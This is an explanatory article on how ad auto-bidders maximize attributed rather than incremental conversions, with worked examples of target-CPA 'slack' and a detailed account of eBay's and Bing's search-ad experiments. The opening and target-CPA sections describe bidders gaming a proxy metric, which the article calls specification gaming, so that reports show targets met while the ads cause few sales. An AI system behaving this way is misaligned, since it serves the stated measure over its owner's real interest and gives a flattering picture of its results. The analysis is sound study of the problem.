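# Automated ad bidders that buy credit for sales that would have happened anyway

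## How automated bidders buy ads and how sales are credited to them

Advertisers buy much of their online space at auction, and software increasingly does the bidding. An auto-bidder is a program that sets a bid for each opportunity to show an ad, based on a goal the advertiser has stated, such as the most sales for a given budget. The program gets its count of sales from attribution, a rule or model that credits each sale to one or more ads. An ad can earn credit for a sale it did not cause. For example, someone who searches for a shop by name, clicks its ad and buys boots might well have bought them through the free link just below. The ad still gets the credit, so buying more clicks like that one helps a bidder maximize credited sales.

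A conversion is the outcome an advertiser wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up. An attributed conversion is one credited to an ad, whether or not the ad caused it, and an incremental conversion is one that would not have happened without the ad. Advertisers want incremental conversions, but auto-bidders mostly maximize attributed ones. Attributed conversions are therefore a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of what its owner wants. AI safety researchers use the term specification gaming for systems that score well on a stated objective without achieving what it was meant to represent. They can look for it in ad bidding, where live systems spend real money and experiments can measure the gap between attributed and incremental conversions.

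### The auction

*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) describes how LinkedIn selects ads. An advertiser might create a campaign with a $1,000 budget, aimed at machine learning engineers. When a member opens LinkedIn, the app sends the ad server a request to fill the free slots in the feed. The server retrieves the campaigns whose target audience includes this member. A machine learning model predicts how likely the member is to respond to each ad, and a bidding algorithm sets a bid for each campaign. The auction then ranks the campaigns by a score that combines the bid with the predicted response. Search ads work similarly, except that advertisers target people mainly by the words they have just typed.

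The price the winner pays depends on the type of auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are $3 and $1, the winner pays $1. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes this rule as widely adopted. An ordinary profit-seeking bidder does best under it by bidding what the slot is worth, because a lower bid would not reduce the price and could lose a slot worth buying. Economists call such an auction truthful. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

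### What advertisers ask for

Advertisers used to enter a bid for each group of keywords. With an auto-bidder, they set a goal and some limits, and the program uses these to calculate a separate bid for every auction (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers). Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists four automated bidding strategies. Two of them are "Maximize conversions", which spends the budget to get as many conversions as possible, and "Maximize conversion value", which spends it to get the highest total value from conversions.

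The other two strategies add a target. Target cost per acquisition (target CPA) sets the average price the advertiser will accept per attributed conversion. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* says that with a $10 target, some conversions may cost more than $10 and some less, but the system tries to keep the average at $10. Target return on ad spend (ROAS) sets the ratio of attributed sales to ad spending that the advertiser wants. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* gives the example of an online shoe store that wants $5 of sales for every $1 spent on ads and so sets a target of 500%.

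Google's system predicts who will convert from many signals, including the device, location, time of day and text of the search. It also uses remarketing lists, which record who has already visited the advertiser's site. Google gives the example of a clothing retailer whose bids may change if a person put a product in the shopping cart last week and is therefore more likely to buy soon. The full cart helps predict a sale, but it is also a sign that the sale may need no ad. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about retargeting, the practice of showing ads to earlier visitors. These people are already more likely to buy, so seeing the ad and buying are correlated even if the ad does nothing.

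### How a purchase becomes an attributed conversion

Rijo (2026), in *Single publisher attribution*, an explainer for the trade site PPC Land, breaks the process on most large platforms into five steps:

1. The advertiser sends the platform a record of each conversion, through a tracking tag on its website, a feed from its server or an upload of sales data.
2. The platform matches the buyer to people it has seen, using cookies, device identifiers, logged-in accounts or scrambled email addresses and phone numbers.
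3. It discards ad exposures that fall outside a set time window before the conversion.
4. It applies a credit rule to the exposures that remain.
5. It reports the result to the advertiser and, in most systems, feeds it back into automated bidding.

By default, Google counts a conversion for 30 days after someone clicks an ad, 3 days after they engage with a video ad and 1 day after an ad appears on their screen, according to its *About conversion windows*. Meta's default has been seven days after a click and one day after a view. An ad can therefore get credit for a conversion by someone who never clicked it. A longer view-through window usually increases the number of these conversions recorded, according to Google's *View-through conversion window*, but it doesn't change the ad's effect on anyone. Smart Bidding optimizes for whichever window the advertiser picks.

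Last-click attribution gives all the credit for a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked. Google's default for most conversion actions is now data-driven attribution, which spreads the credit over several ads. According to Google's *About data-driven attribution*, the model compares the paths of customers who converted with the paths of customers who did not, and gives more credit to the interactions that raise the probability of a conversion. This is better than last-click for deciding which of several ads deserves more credit. It is a weaker guide to whether the advertiser needed any of them, since people who click on a shop's own ad may differ from other people in what they had already decided to buy. Rijo (2026) objects more generally in *Explaining incrementality* that attribution models divide credit among the ads that came before a purchase without establishing that the purchase would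 not have happened without them.

Each platform also tracks only its own ads, so several can claim the same sale. Rijo gives the invented example of a retailer with 1,000 online orders in a month, of which Meta reports 620, Google 540 and TikTok 180. Together they claim 1,340 sales, even though each platform has followed its own rules correctly. This double counting is a separate problem from crediting ads for sales they didn't cause. Removing the duplicates would bring the total down to at most 1,000, but it wouldn't show how many of those sales the ads produced.

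### Two shoppers

Let p1 be the probability that a person buys if shown the ad, and p0 the probability that the same person buys if not shown it, called the baseline probability. Let v be the value of a sale to the advertiser. If the ad gets full credit whenever the person buys, a click is worth v·p1 to a bidder that maximizes credit, but only v·(p1 − p0) to the advertiser.

The distinction has been in the technical literature for more than a decade. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) distinguishes "value-based" bids, which are proportional to p1, from "lift-based" bids, which are proportional to p1 − p0. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) gives the ad's fair share of credit for a conversion as (p1 − p0)/p1, whereas last-touch attribution sets that share to 1.

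In this simplified example, an advertiser has $1,000 to spend on ads to one of two kinds of shopper, and everyone shown the ad clicks on it. A brand searcher, who has typed the advertiser's name, buys with probability 0.50 after the ad and 0.49 without it, and the click costs $1. A new shopper, who has never dealt with the advertiser, buys with probability 0.03 after the ad and 0.01 without it, and the click costs $0.40.

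| | Brand searcher | New shopper |
|---|---|---|
| p1 (buys if shown the ad) | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| p0 (buys anyway) | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Price of a click | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Clicks for $1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Attributed conversions | 500 | 75 |
| Incremental conversions | 10 | 50 |
| Cost per attributed conversion | $2.00 | $13.33 |
| Cost per incremental conversion | $100.00 | $20.00 |

Brand searchers are more than six times as good a buy as new shoppers when measured by the attributed conversions reported to the bidder, but five times worse when measured by incremental conversions, which are what the advertiser cares about. The ad caused 2% of the conversions attributed to it among brand searchers and two thirds among new shoppers. The cannibalization rate, the share of attributed conversions that are not incremental, is therefore 98% and 33% respectively.

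If v is $50, the brand campaign reports $25,000 of sales on $1,000 of advertising, a ROAS of 2,500%, but the ads brought in $500, half of what they cost. The campaign for new shoppers reports a ROAS of only 375%, but its ads brought in $2,500. A bidder told to get the most conversions for its budget will buy every brand click on offer before it buys any from new shoppers. This happens even though the predictions in the table are perfect and the bidder follows its objective exactly.

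These numbers were chosen to make the reversal obvious, and real brand searches do not always follow the same pattern. If a rival's ad would take the top of the page without the advertiser's ad there, some people who searched for the advertiser by name may buy from the rival. In that case, p0 is well below p1, and the brand click may be worth its price.

### Why an average target makes it worse

A target CPA might seem to guard against waste, since it limits what the advertiser pays per sale. But the limit applies to an average over all the clicks the bidder buys. Let x be 1 if the bidder buys a given click and 0 if it does not, let c be the price of the click, and let T be the target. The bidder's problem is to

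maximize Σ p1·x, subject to Σ c·x ≤ T · Σ p1·x.

The constraint keeps total spending at or below T times the number of attributed conversions. Now attach a multiplier λ to it, equal to the number of extra attributed conversions that one more dollar of permitted spending would bring. Buying a click adds p1 to the score. It also changes the room left under the constraint by T·p1 − c, which is worth λ·(T·p1 − c) in conversions. The bidder should therefore buy the click whenever

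p1 + λ·(T·p1 − c) ≥ 0, that is, whenever c ≤ p1·(T + 1/λ).

In a second-price auction, a bid of p1·(T + 1/λ) wins exactly those clicks, as Aggarwal and colleagues derive. If every click had to meet the target on its own, the highest acceptable price would be p1·T. The bidder adds 1/λ to T, and this term is positive whenever the constraint binds. In *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) prove for their model that the constraint always binds, so the bidder spends right up to the target, and that its bid per conversion never falls below T.

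To exceed the target on some clicks, the bidder needs others that cost less than the target per attributed conversion, and brand clicks are ideal for that. Suppose the target T is $10 and the bidder buys 1,000 brand clicks at $1 each. They yield 500 attributed conversions for $1,000, where the target would have allowed $5,000, which leaves $4,000 of slack. Suppose also that competition has pushed clicks from new shoppers up to $1.50, or $50 per attributed conversion. A campaign limited to new shoppers would buy none of these clicks at this target. With the slack, the bidder can buy 3,333 of them for $5,000 and get 100 attributed conversions, because the target allows $1,000 for those conversions and the slack covers the other $4,000. The whole campaign has then spent $6,000 on 600 attributed conversions, exactly $10 each, so the advertiser's report shows that it met the target. However, the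 ads caused only about 77 sales, at roughly $78 each, and each sale is worth $50.

Slack can pay for worthwhile ads. At the earlier price of $0.40 a click, new shoppers cost $13.33 per attributed conversion, so a bidder with a $10 target could reach them only if brand clicks brought its average down. They cost $20 per incremental conversion, well below the $50 each sale was worth. But the advertiser can't tell from the average whether the slack was spent well or wasted.

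An advertiser can also lower the target. Mehta and Perlroth show that if the platform keeps to its announced auction rules, a profit-seeking advertiser can choose T so that its bid on the last conversion equals that conversion's value, and then targeting an average does no harm. They also find that an advertiser who suspects the platform of raising minimum prices after seeing the bids does better with a target CPA than with a fixed bid per conversion. But their model assumes every conversion is worth the full v. If half of a campaign's credited sales would have happened anyway, the advertiser has to know which half before it can pick the right target. In the example, only a target of $2 or less would exclude the $1.50 clicks entirely.

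The argument depends on the second-price rule, under which a brand click can cost far less than the bid. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) shows that in a first-price auction, a bidder with no budget limit that applies one multiplier to all its bids does best by bidding exactly T·p1. It pays what it bids, so every conversion costs T and there is no slack. A more flexible bidder could still recover the slack by lowering its bids on brand clicks alone to just above the competition.

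A limited budget can also leave some of the slack unused, because the money may run out while the average cost is still below the target. Google announced a change to this starting August 17, 2026. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* says that a budget-limited campaign with a $10 target that has been paying $5 per conversion will pay closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. If the cost per conversion doubles and the campaign still spends its whole budget, it will get half as many conversions. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* says the change is meant to make results more predictable, since they used to shift when advertisers adjusted their budgets. The change makes the choice of target more important for an advertiser whose low average cost came from brand clicks.

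In a truthful auction, the bid under each of these goals is proportional to p1. With only a budget, the bid is p1 divided by the budget's own multiplier. With a CPA target of T, it is p1·(T + 1/λ). With a ROAS target, p1 is weighted by the value of the sale. None of these formulas includes the baseline p0.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it a target. Attributed conversions may track an ad's real effect fairly well when an advertiser only reads them in a report, but a bidder that maximizes them will buy the clicks that earn credit for the least money, including clicks whose credit does not match their real effect.

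### Why it takes an experiment to find p0

A platform can estimate p1 from its records by counting how many people of a certain kind bought after seeing the ad, but it cannot estimate p0 this way because nobody observes what those people would have done without the ad. People who did not see the ad are a poor stand-in, since the system picked its audience partly for being likely to buy. Statistical adjustment has a poor record of correcting for this difference. Gordon and colleagues describe a reanalysis of 15 Facebook ad experiments in which methods without randomization overestimated most of the effects and underestimated some, despite rich data on users.

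A holdout test, also called a lift test, solves the problem for groups. The experimenter randomly assigns people to a treatment group, which can see the ads, or a control group, which cannot. With enough people, the two groups differ only in the advertising. The control group's purchase rate then estimates the average p0 of both groups, and the treatment group's rate minus the control group's rate estimates the average of p1 − p0.

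Chance is the main obstacle. With 1,000 of the example's brand searchers in each group, the expected purchases are 500 and 490, but luck alone typically moves the difference by about 22 either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 39,000 brand searchers per group, compared with about 760 new shoppers per group. When many people would buy without the ads and the ads add few sales, the ads get credit for sales they didn't cause, and experiments to measure their effect are expensive. Gordon and colleagues cite 25 display-ad experiments with at least 500,000 people each, most of which left a margin of uncertainty on return on ad spend (ROAS) more than 100 percentage points wide.

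Experimenters also have to decide what the control group sees. Rijo sets out three designs:

- The advertiser can pay to show the control group a charity's ad, which keeps the groups comparable but costs money for nothing.
- It can randomize people before any ads go out and compare everyone in both groups, which is cheap but dilutes the effect with people who never came across an ad.
- With "ghost ads", the platform runs its usual auction for the control group, records where the advertiser's ad would have appeared, and shows something else. The analyst can then compare people who saw the ad with people who would have seen it.

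Google's user-level lift tests require at least 150 conversions in the treatment group, 65 in the control group and $5,000 in spending.

In a geo experiment, the advertiser divides a market into regions, randomly assigns the regions, rather than people, to treatment or control, and changes its spending in the treatment regions. *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (2026) describes the common "go-dark" version, in which spending drops to zero in the treatment regions and continues as normal in the control regions. Spending then returns to normal for a cooldown period while leftover effects fade. The analyst divides the difference in revenue by the difference in spending to get the incremental return on ad spend, as defined in *Optimized Supergeo Design* (2025). The calculation uses only regional totals, so the advertiser does not need to track individuals,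 which has become a large advantage as privacy rules have tightened. eBay used a geo experiment when it halted its Google search ads in a sample of cities.

Regions are hard to experiment on because there are few of them and they are unlike one another. Experimenters often pair similar regions and randomize within each pair, but *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) notes that New York City, for example, is too large to have a match. People also see an ad in one region and buy in another, which makes the comparison less reliable.

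Some experiments find that platforms claim too little credit. Rijo reports a May 2026 finding by the measurement firm Measured that platform reports can understate the incremental value of YouTube and of Google's Demand Gen campaigns by as much as a factor of four. A credit rule can miss sales that an ad caused, for instance when someone sees a video and buys after the window has closed, as well as count sales that the ad didn't cause. Both kinds of error shift a bidder towards ads shown close to the purchase and away from ads that work slowly.

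An experiment also doesn't give the bidder a p0 for the next auction. It measures an average over a group of people and a period of days or weeks, whereas the auto-bidder has to decide immediately how much to bid for one person. Most bidders learn from attributed conversions because these arrive quickly and include the details of each click, although some engineers have built bidders that estimate p1 − p0 instead.

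## eBay's experiments with switching off search ads

In 2012 and 2013 eBay switched off some of its search ads to see whether it would lose sales. Three economists who worked at its research lab, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), reported in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* that ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Ads on other searches brought in about 37 cents of revenue for each dollar spent, a loss of 63%. Regressions of the kind advertisers commonly use gave an estimate of $17 or more per dollar for the same ads.

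eBay bought these ads with algorithms that it updated daily and that automatically sent bids on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Tom Fastner, an architect at eBay, put the number of keywords at 170 million in an interview with Tullett (2012), *Inside eBay's business intelligence*. At nine each morning, eBay sent the search engines a file of new bids chosen to reach the top five places. Fastner thought that this project alone had probably paid for everything the data team had bought, and that a single missed file could cost millions.

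The experiments tested the ads but not the bidding software, so they can't show how the algorithms learned. Fastner's description of bidding for a rank also leaves it unclear whether the algorithms were maximizing credited sales. But the experiments measure the gap between credited sales and the extra sales the ads caused, which a bidder maximizing credited sales could exploit.

eBay had tried something similar in June 2007, when it stopped its Google ads for about a week. In InternetNews' *EBay Resumes Google Advertising* (2007), a spokeswoman called the test successful and said that eBay depended less on Google than some people had thought. However, eBay had moved the money to Yahoo, AOL and MSN in the meantime, so the pause could not show what would happen with fewer ads overall. A source also told InternetNews that eBay was annoyed about a protest party Google had planned during eBay's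 annual conference.

### Searches for eBay by name

Someone who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine probably means to go to eBay, and the unpaid search result would take them there.

In March 2012 eBay stopped its ads on all searches containing its name on Yahoo and MSN, Microsoft's search platform, and kept them running on Google. Daily clicks from MSN to eBay fell by 5.6%, but some of that drop could have been seasonal, because people shop more at some times of year than at others. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis therefore compared the change on MSN with the change on Google over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. They estimated that stopping the ads lost eBay only 0.5% of its clicks from MSN.

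The 99.5% refers to all clicks, paid and free. Free links recovered about 98.5% of the clicks that eBay had been paying for. The 99.5% estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so a loss of 4% of all clicks would also fit the data. Even then, free links would have replaced nearly nine tenths of the paid clicks.

eBay repeated the test on Google in July 2012, and total traffic from Google fell by 3%. This time it had no brand campaign running elsewhere to serve as a control. On MSN, the same kind of before-and-after comparison had overstated the loss about tenfold, so the true loss on Google was probably smaller than 3%. When eBay switched the ads back on, clicks moved from the free links back to the paid ones, and eBay was again paying for visitors it had been getting for nothing.

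These two tests measured clicks, but a third, in Germany in January 2013, measured sales. eBay stopped its brand ads in 8 of the 16 German states, which it chose at random. In their *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report that the ads had no measurable effect on sales. Their main estimate of the effect is −0.14%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

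With only 16 states and a few weeks of data, the German test could have missed an effect of 1% or even nearly 2% of sales. Clicks on ads for a company's own name tend to be cheap, so an effect of that size might have paid for the ads. The main evidence against eBay's brand ads is therefore the click data. If nearly everyone who would have clicked the ad clicks the free link instead, the ad can add few sales.

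Advertising agencies often defend brand ads as protection against rivals, who could otherwise buy the top of the page. Blake and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Two competitors would both save money if neither bought any brand keywords, but each is tempted to take some of the other's traffic, so both end up paying the search engine. After eBay stopped bidding on its own name, they saw no potential competitors start bidding on it, although some retailers bid on broad phrases like "ebay shoes" both before and after. The result therefore applies to a company that no rival was trying to displace from the top of the page. Experiments on Bing have since measured the effect of brand ads for other companies, including those with rivals' ads on the page.

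eBay acted on the finding. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, had five years of bidding data from Bing, and eBay's experiment is visible in it. eBay advertised regularly on its own name until the second quarter of 2012, paused, went back to its old habits, and then gave up the ads in 2013 except for a short spell that looks like another experiment.

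### Searches for everything else

A search for "cell phone" or "used gibson les paul" is a harder case. The person may not know that eBay sells the item, and eBay may not appear among the free results, so an ad could produce a sale that would otherwise have gone to another shop or not happened at all.

To test these ads, eBay used a new Google feature that let advertisers set bids by region. The audience-measurement company Nielsen divides the United States into 210 market areas, such as the one that covers San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. The economists picked 133 areas at random and split them into groups of 68 and 65, rejecting several splits in which the two groups' past sales had not moved together. A coin toss then selected the group of 68 to lose its ads. eBay stopped all its non-brand bidding there for about 60 days in the spring and summer of 2012 and continued as usual in the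 other 142 areas.

Blake and colleagues threw out some of the draws, so the choice of areas was not purely random. As a check, they reran the analysis using only the first step, the random choice of 133 candidates. The estimated effect of the ads fell to 0.2% of sales, though with a larger margin of error. They conclude that if the matching introduced a bias, it made the ads look more effective than they were.

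eBay attributed a sale to an ad when the buyer had clicked a paid Google link in the previous 24 hours. By this rule, attributed sales in the areas without ads fell by more than 72%. Total sales barely moved: the ads added 0.66%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%, so the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists counted only fixed-price sales here, since buyers from both kinds of area compete in eBay's auctions, but including the auctions gave similar results.

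Attributed sales in the areas without ads did not fall to zero, because Google sometimes misjudges where a searcher is and because eBay located buyers by their shipping address. Someone who clicked an ad while traveling and had the purchase sent home would count as a buyer in their home area. Such errors make the measured effect smaller than the true one. If the areas without ads still effectively received 28% of them, the true effect would be closer to 0.9% than to 0.66%. Blake and colleagues argue that a second method, which uses the actual changes in spending, avoids this problem, and it gives almost the same answer as the first.

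Some practitioners thought that eBay was bad at search advertising. Search Engine Land's *eBay's "Paid Search Is Ineffective" Study Gains Buzz And Skeptics, Again* gave examples of eBay ads that should never have run, and objected that the experiment treated ad copy and keyword strategy as if they did not matter. The objection has some force, because the test measured the average effect of all eBay's search ads, which can hide good ads among bad ones. The economists looked for products where the ads worked. Of 38 broad categories, one showed a significant effect, which chance alone could explain. Of 378 narrower ones, fewer than 5% were significant at the 5% level, again no more than chance would produce. This makes it unlikely that eBay was wasting money on some kinds of product and earning it back on others, but it doesn't show how better-written ads would have done.

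### Extra clicks without extra sales

Google had also studied what happens when advertisers switch off search ads. When eBay's results became public in March 2013, a Google spokesman declined to discuss them specifically but said that more than 89% of search ad clicks were "incremental", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. An 89% figure for clicks and a result near zero for sales can both be true.

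The 89% comes from *Incremental Clicks Impact Of Search Advertising*, a study by Chan, Yuan and colleagues at Google. They used observational data rather than experiments. Their software looked for advertisers whose daily spending on search ads had dropped by more than 95%, and a statistical model predicted how many clicks each would have received if it had kept spending. They analyzed 446 such pauses in four countries between October 2010 and March 2011, after discarding the roughly 45% of cases that failed their quality checks.

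For each pause, they calculated the share of lost paid clicks that free clicks did not replace. In their example, an advertiser gets 300 paid and 400 free clicks a month. When it stops its ads, the free clicks rise to 500. The total falls by 200, so two thirds of the 300 paid clicks were incremental. Across all 446 pauses, the average was 91%, or 89% when advertisers with more paid clicks counted for more.

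A follow-up, *Impact of Organic Ranking on Ad Click Incrementality* (Chan and Van Alstine, 2012), found that the share of ad clicks that were incremental depended on where the advertiser's free link appeared. The share was 96% when the link ranked fifth or lower and averaged 50% when it ranked first. The result for eBay's name on MSN, about 1.5%, is far below even the 50% average, but a first-ranked link can also appear on searches by people who have not yet chosen a shop.

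eBay's non-brand ads also produced extra clicks. In the areas without ads, paid clicks fell by 41% and total clicks by 2%. The overall loss was about 58% of the lost paid clicks, so more than half of the paid clicks were incremental by Google's definition. (Blake and colleagues call the remaining 42% "newly acquired", but that is the share the free links recovered, and elsewhere they agree that most of the paid clicks were not recovered.) Yet sales hardly changed.

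One reason is that a shopper can arrive at eBay several times in one sitting. Someone looking for a guitar might click through from Google, go back to compare prices, and click through again before buying. Without the ads, that person may click fewer times and still buy the guitar. Other shoppers type eBay's address into the browser, which Google's study did not count. When the economists measured whole visits instead of clicks, a 1% drop in visits that began with an ad led to a 0.5% rise in visits from free search results and a 0.23% rise in visits by people who went straight to the site. These percentages have different bases, so they cannot be added to get a recovery rate of 73%, but the economists concluded that most of the lost traffic, and perhaps all of it, reached eBay another way.

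Chan and colleagues state plainly that they did not estimate extra conversions. They do offer a rule for deciding whether ads are worthwhile. Let v be the value of a paid click, c its price, r the value of a free click relative to a paid one, and I the incremental share of paid clicks. Ads are profitable if

(v − c)/v > r·(1 − I).

Suppose a paid click is worth $1 and costs $0.50, free clicks are worth just as much, and I is 58%, as at eBay. The left side is then 50% and the right side 42%, so the rule favors buying the ads. But an advertiser would normally calculate v from the sales that follow a click, and the rule then counts every sale after an incremental click as incremental too. At eBay, most of those sales would evidently have happened without the ads. Both of Google's papers recommend randomized experiments, and the spokesman who cited the 89% figure also encouraged advertisers to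 experiment with their own campaigns.

### Why ordinary regressions overstated the return

A newspaper ad costs the same however many readers respond to it. A search advertiser pays for each click, so its spending rises when more people are looking for things to buy. Sales also rise then, with or without the ads. Economists call this an endogeneity problem because shoppers' intentions drive both sales and the ad spending that is supposed to cause them.

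In eBay's data from before the test, Blake and colleagues found that areas and days with 10% more ad spending had about 9% more revenue. Much of that association arises because large areas have more of both, and some days are busier everywhere. After they controlled for area and date, 10% more spending went with 1.3% more revenue. These controls don't account for weeks when people in one area happen to want more guitars, search for them, click on ads and buy. When they used only the differences in spending that the experiment created, 10% more spending raised revenue by about 0.02%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

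To turn these estimates into a return on investment, let R1 be revenue with the ads, R0 revenue without them, and S the amount spent. The return is

ROI = (R1 − R0)/S − 1.

At an ROI of zero, the ads bring in exactly what they cost. The experiment gives β, the proportional increase in revenue due to the ads, which equals (R1 − R0)/R0. So R0 is R1/(1 + β), and substituting this into the first formula gives

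ROI = β/(1 + β) · R1/S − 1.

The experiment gave an estimate of 0.00659 for β. eBay's revenue and spending figures were confidential, so the economists used public estimates of $2,880.64 million in US revenue and $51 million in spending on search ads. Revenue here means eBay's income from its marketplace, which is close to a constant fraction of the value of the goods sold. Dividing 0.00659 by 1.00659 gives 0.00655, and multiplying that by $2,880.64 million gives $18.9 million of extra revenue. This is 37% of the $51 million spent, a return of −63%.

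The same formula works for the regressions once their coefficients are converted into the effect of switching the ads on. The middle column below shows each method's estimate of how much of eBay's US revenue came from the ads.

| Method | Revenue due to the ads | ROI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | $2,179 million | 4,173% | 4,139% to 4,205% |
| Regression with area and date controls | $883 million | 1,632% | 697% to 2,265% |
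| Experiment | $18.9 million | −63% | −124% to −3% |

If the simple regression were right, three quarters of eBay's US revenue would have depended on search ads. Its confidence interval is by far the narrowest of the three relative to the estimate. More data would have narrowed the interval further without correcting the estimate's bias, because the interval reflects only random error.

Google's advice to advertisers at the time had the same flaw. In March 2013 its help pages told them to take the revenue from sales made through their ads, subtract the cost of the ads, and divide by that cost. This counts every attributed sale as one that the ads caused. Blake and colleagues did not publish attributed sales in dollars, so eBay's cannibalization rate is unknown. But if attributed revenue covered the $51 million, the $18.9 million that the ads added was at most 37% of that revenue, and the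 cannibalization rate was at least 63%.

### How firm the −63% is

The experiment found no statistically significant effect of the ads on sales, yet the confidence interval for the return on ad spending lies entirely below zero. Both can be true because the ads had to raise revenue by 1.8% to earn back the $51 million spent on them, and the top of the confidence interval for their effect was about 1.74%. The interval for the return also extends below −100%, which would mean that the ads reduced sales. This is hard to believe, but the data cannot exclude it.

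The estimated return depends heavily on the $51 million figure, which is rough. Schwartz, in *Google's Top AdWords Advertisers*, reported on a leaked Google document that put eBay's spending in June 2010 at $4.25 million, and Blake and colleagues multiplied this by 12. This is an outside estimate of eBay's spending on all its Google search ads two years before the test, and it presumably includes the brand ads that this experiment left out. If half of it went on brand ads, the same $18.9 million of extra revenue would mean a return of −26%. Schwartz also mentions rumors that eBay spent around $26 million a month, which would mean a return of −94%. Rao and Simonov write that eBay saved more than $50 million a year by dropping its brand ads alone. If that is right, its total spending on search ads must have been well above $51 million.

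Another calculation in the supplement uses revenue and spending in dollars for each area and day instead of the public estimates. By this calculation, an extra dollar of spending brought in about 20 cents, a return of −80%. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval of about −112% to −49%. A few very large areas and unusually busy days strongly influence a calculation in dollars, so the economists preferred percentages and treated −63% as the cautious figure. Tadelis (2023), *Targeted Digital Advertising*, a set of slides summarizing this and later work, gives a return of −80% overall and −100% for eBay's own name. The estimates differ in size, but the evidence that eBay's search ads lost money in the short run is fairly strong.

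### The customers who responded

The small average effect came from a minority of customers. The economists sorted eBay's users by how many purchases they had made in the year before the test, and compared each group's spending in areas with and without ads. The ads had their largest effect on people who had never bought from eBay. They also increased purchases by people who had bought once or twice in the past year, but had almost no effect on people who had bought three times or more.

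Sorting users by the time since their last purchase gave a similar result. The ads had no effect on people who had bought something that day, or one or two months earlier, but a large effect on people who had not bought anything for more than a year. Blake and colleagues take this as evidence that search ads work by informing people. A newcomer can learn from an ad that eBay has a guitar for sale, whereas a regular customer already knows to look there.

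Most of the ad spending still went on clicks by regular customers. The more often people bought from eBay, the more likely they were to have clicked on one of its ads before at least one purchase that year. Even those who bought more than 50 times a year arrived through a paid link for about 4% of their purchases. Regular customers were likely to buy without seeing an ad, and they produced a large share of the attributed sales, so a bidder that learned from those sales would have rated them as excellent prospects.

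A keyword bid alone could not have separated newcomers from regular customers, because both can search for "used gibson les paul". The economists also tested whether the effect varied with local income, unemployment, household size or population, and found no significant differences. Each person's purchase history did predict the effect. eBay had those histories but could not yet use them to choose who saw its search ads, because the economists noted that targeting individuals was not feasible at the time.

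The finding about new customers also supports the best argument for the ads. The experiment counted purchases over about two months, but a new customer may keep buying for years. Matt Ackley, who had overseen eBay's 2007 pause and later worked at the marketing software company Marin, complained that the study did not seem to recognize this. Blake and colleagues reply that most of the spending went on people who already knew the site well, which limits any long-term benefit. They did not calculate how much a new customer would have to be worth over a lifetime to justify the cost.

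On the study's main figures, the ads fell about $32 million short of paying for themselves, so later purchases would have had to bring in 1.7 times as much as the immediate ones. That is possible for customers who stay for years, and a 60-day test can't rule it out. But it would justify only the ads that reached new and lapsed customers. Money spent on frequent buyers, or on people who had typed eBay's name and so already knew about it, would still be wasted.

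eBay was also unusually famous, which limits how far its results apply to other companies. Blake and colleagues expected them to hold for other large, well-known brands but not necessarily for small or new ones. A new shop has few existing customers to waste money on. It also has no good free link to fall back on, because Google's ranking favored sites that many other sites already linked to, so someone searching for its products would probably never see it without an ad. Tadelis's slides suggest that search ads probably work much better for small and medium-sized businesses than they did for eBay, but that the effect there is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to measure.

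## Brand-search experiments on Bing and how firms responded

eBay faced no rival for the top of the page, so its experiments left open what brand ads do for a company that does. Economists using data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, have since studied this for hundreds of other brands. They found that a brand ad can be nearly worthless or a reasonable purchase, depending largely on who else is advertising.

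### Brand ads without competition

Simonov, Nosko and Rao published one of these studies in 2018. They used experiments in which Bing randomly varied the ads at the top of the results page. Their analysis covered 824 brands, according to their *Online Supplement for "Competition and Crowd-out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search"* (2017). The control groups did not differ significantly in how often people clicked each kind of link, so the economists could compare the experimental groups directly.

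When no rival advertised, a brand's own ad increased its traffic from the search results page by 1–4%, and by less for larger brands. Most people who clicked the ad would otherwise have clicked a free link. Simonov and colleagues detected the ad drawing clicks from the brand's free links as far down as the sixth position.

Rao and Simonov give two figures from this work for how much a brand's ad raises the probability that a searcher clicks through to the brand. With no rival ads on the page, the true increase is 0.014. The usual naive measure puts it at 0.4, because it credits the ad with every click it receives. So if 1,000 people search for the brand, about 400 click the ad, but only 14 of those visits are extra. The brand pays for all 400 clicks, so each extra visit costs about 29 times the listed price of a click (400/14).

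Rao and Simonov treat $0.06 as a representative price for a click on a brand keyword. At that price, the brand spends $24 and pays $1.71 per extra visit. Their representative price for a click on other keywords is $0.80. If all of those other clicks are incremental, brand ads cost about twice as much per extra visit, even though each brand click costs about one-thirteenth as much.

### Rivals at the top of the page

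Rivals' ads can draw away some of the people who search for a brand by name. Chicago Booth's *How Do You Get People to Pay to Use a Mobile App?* gives the example of Ann Taylor paying to appear at the top of a search for Macy's. Simonov, Nosko and Rao found that rivals took 1–5% of a brand's clicks when their ads appeared below the brand's own ad, and 18–42% when the brand did not advertise on its own name.

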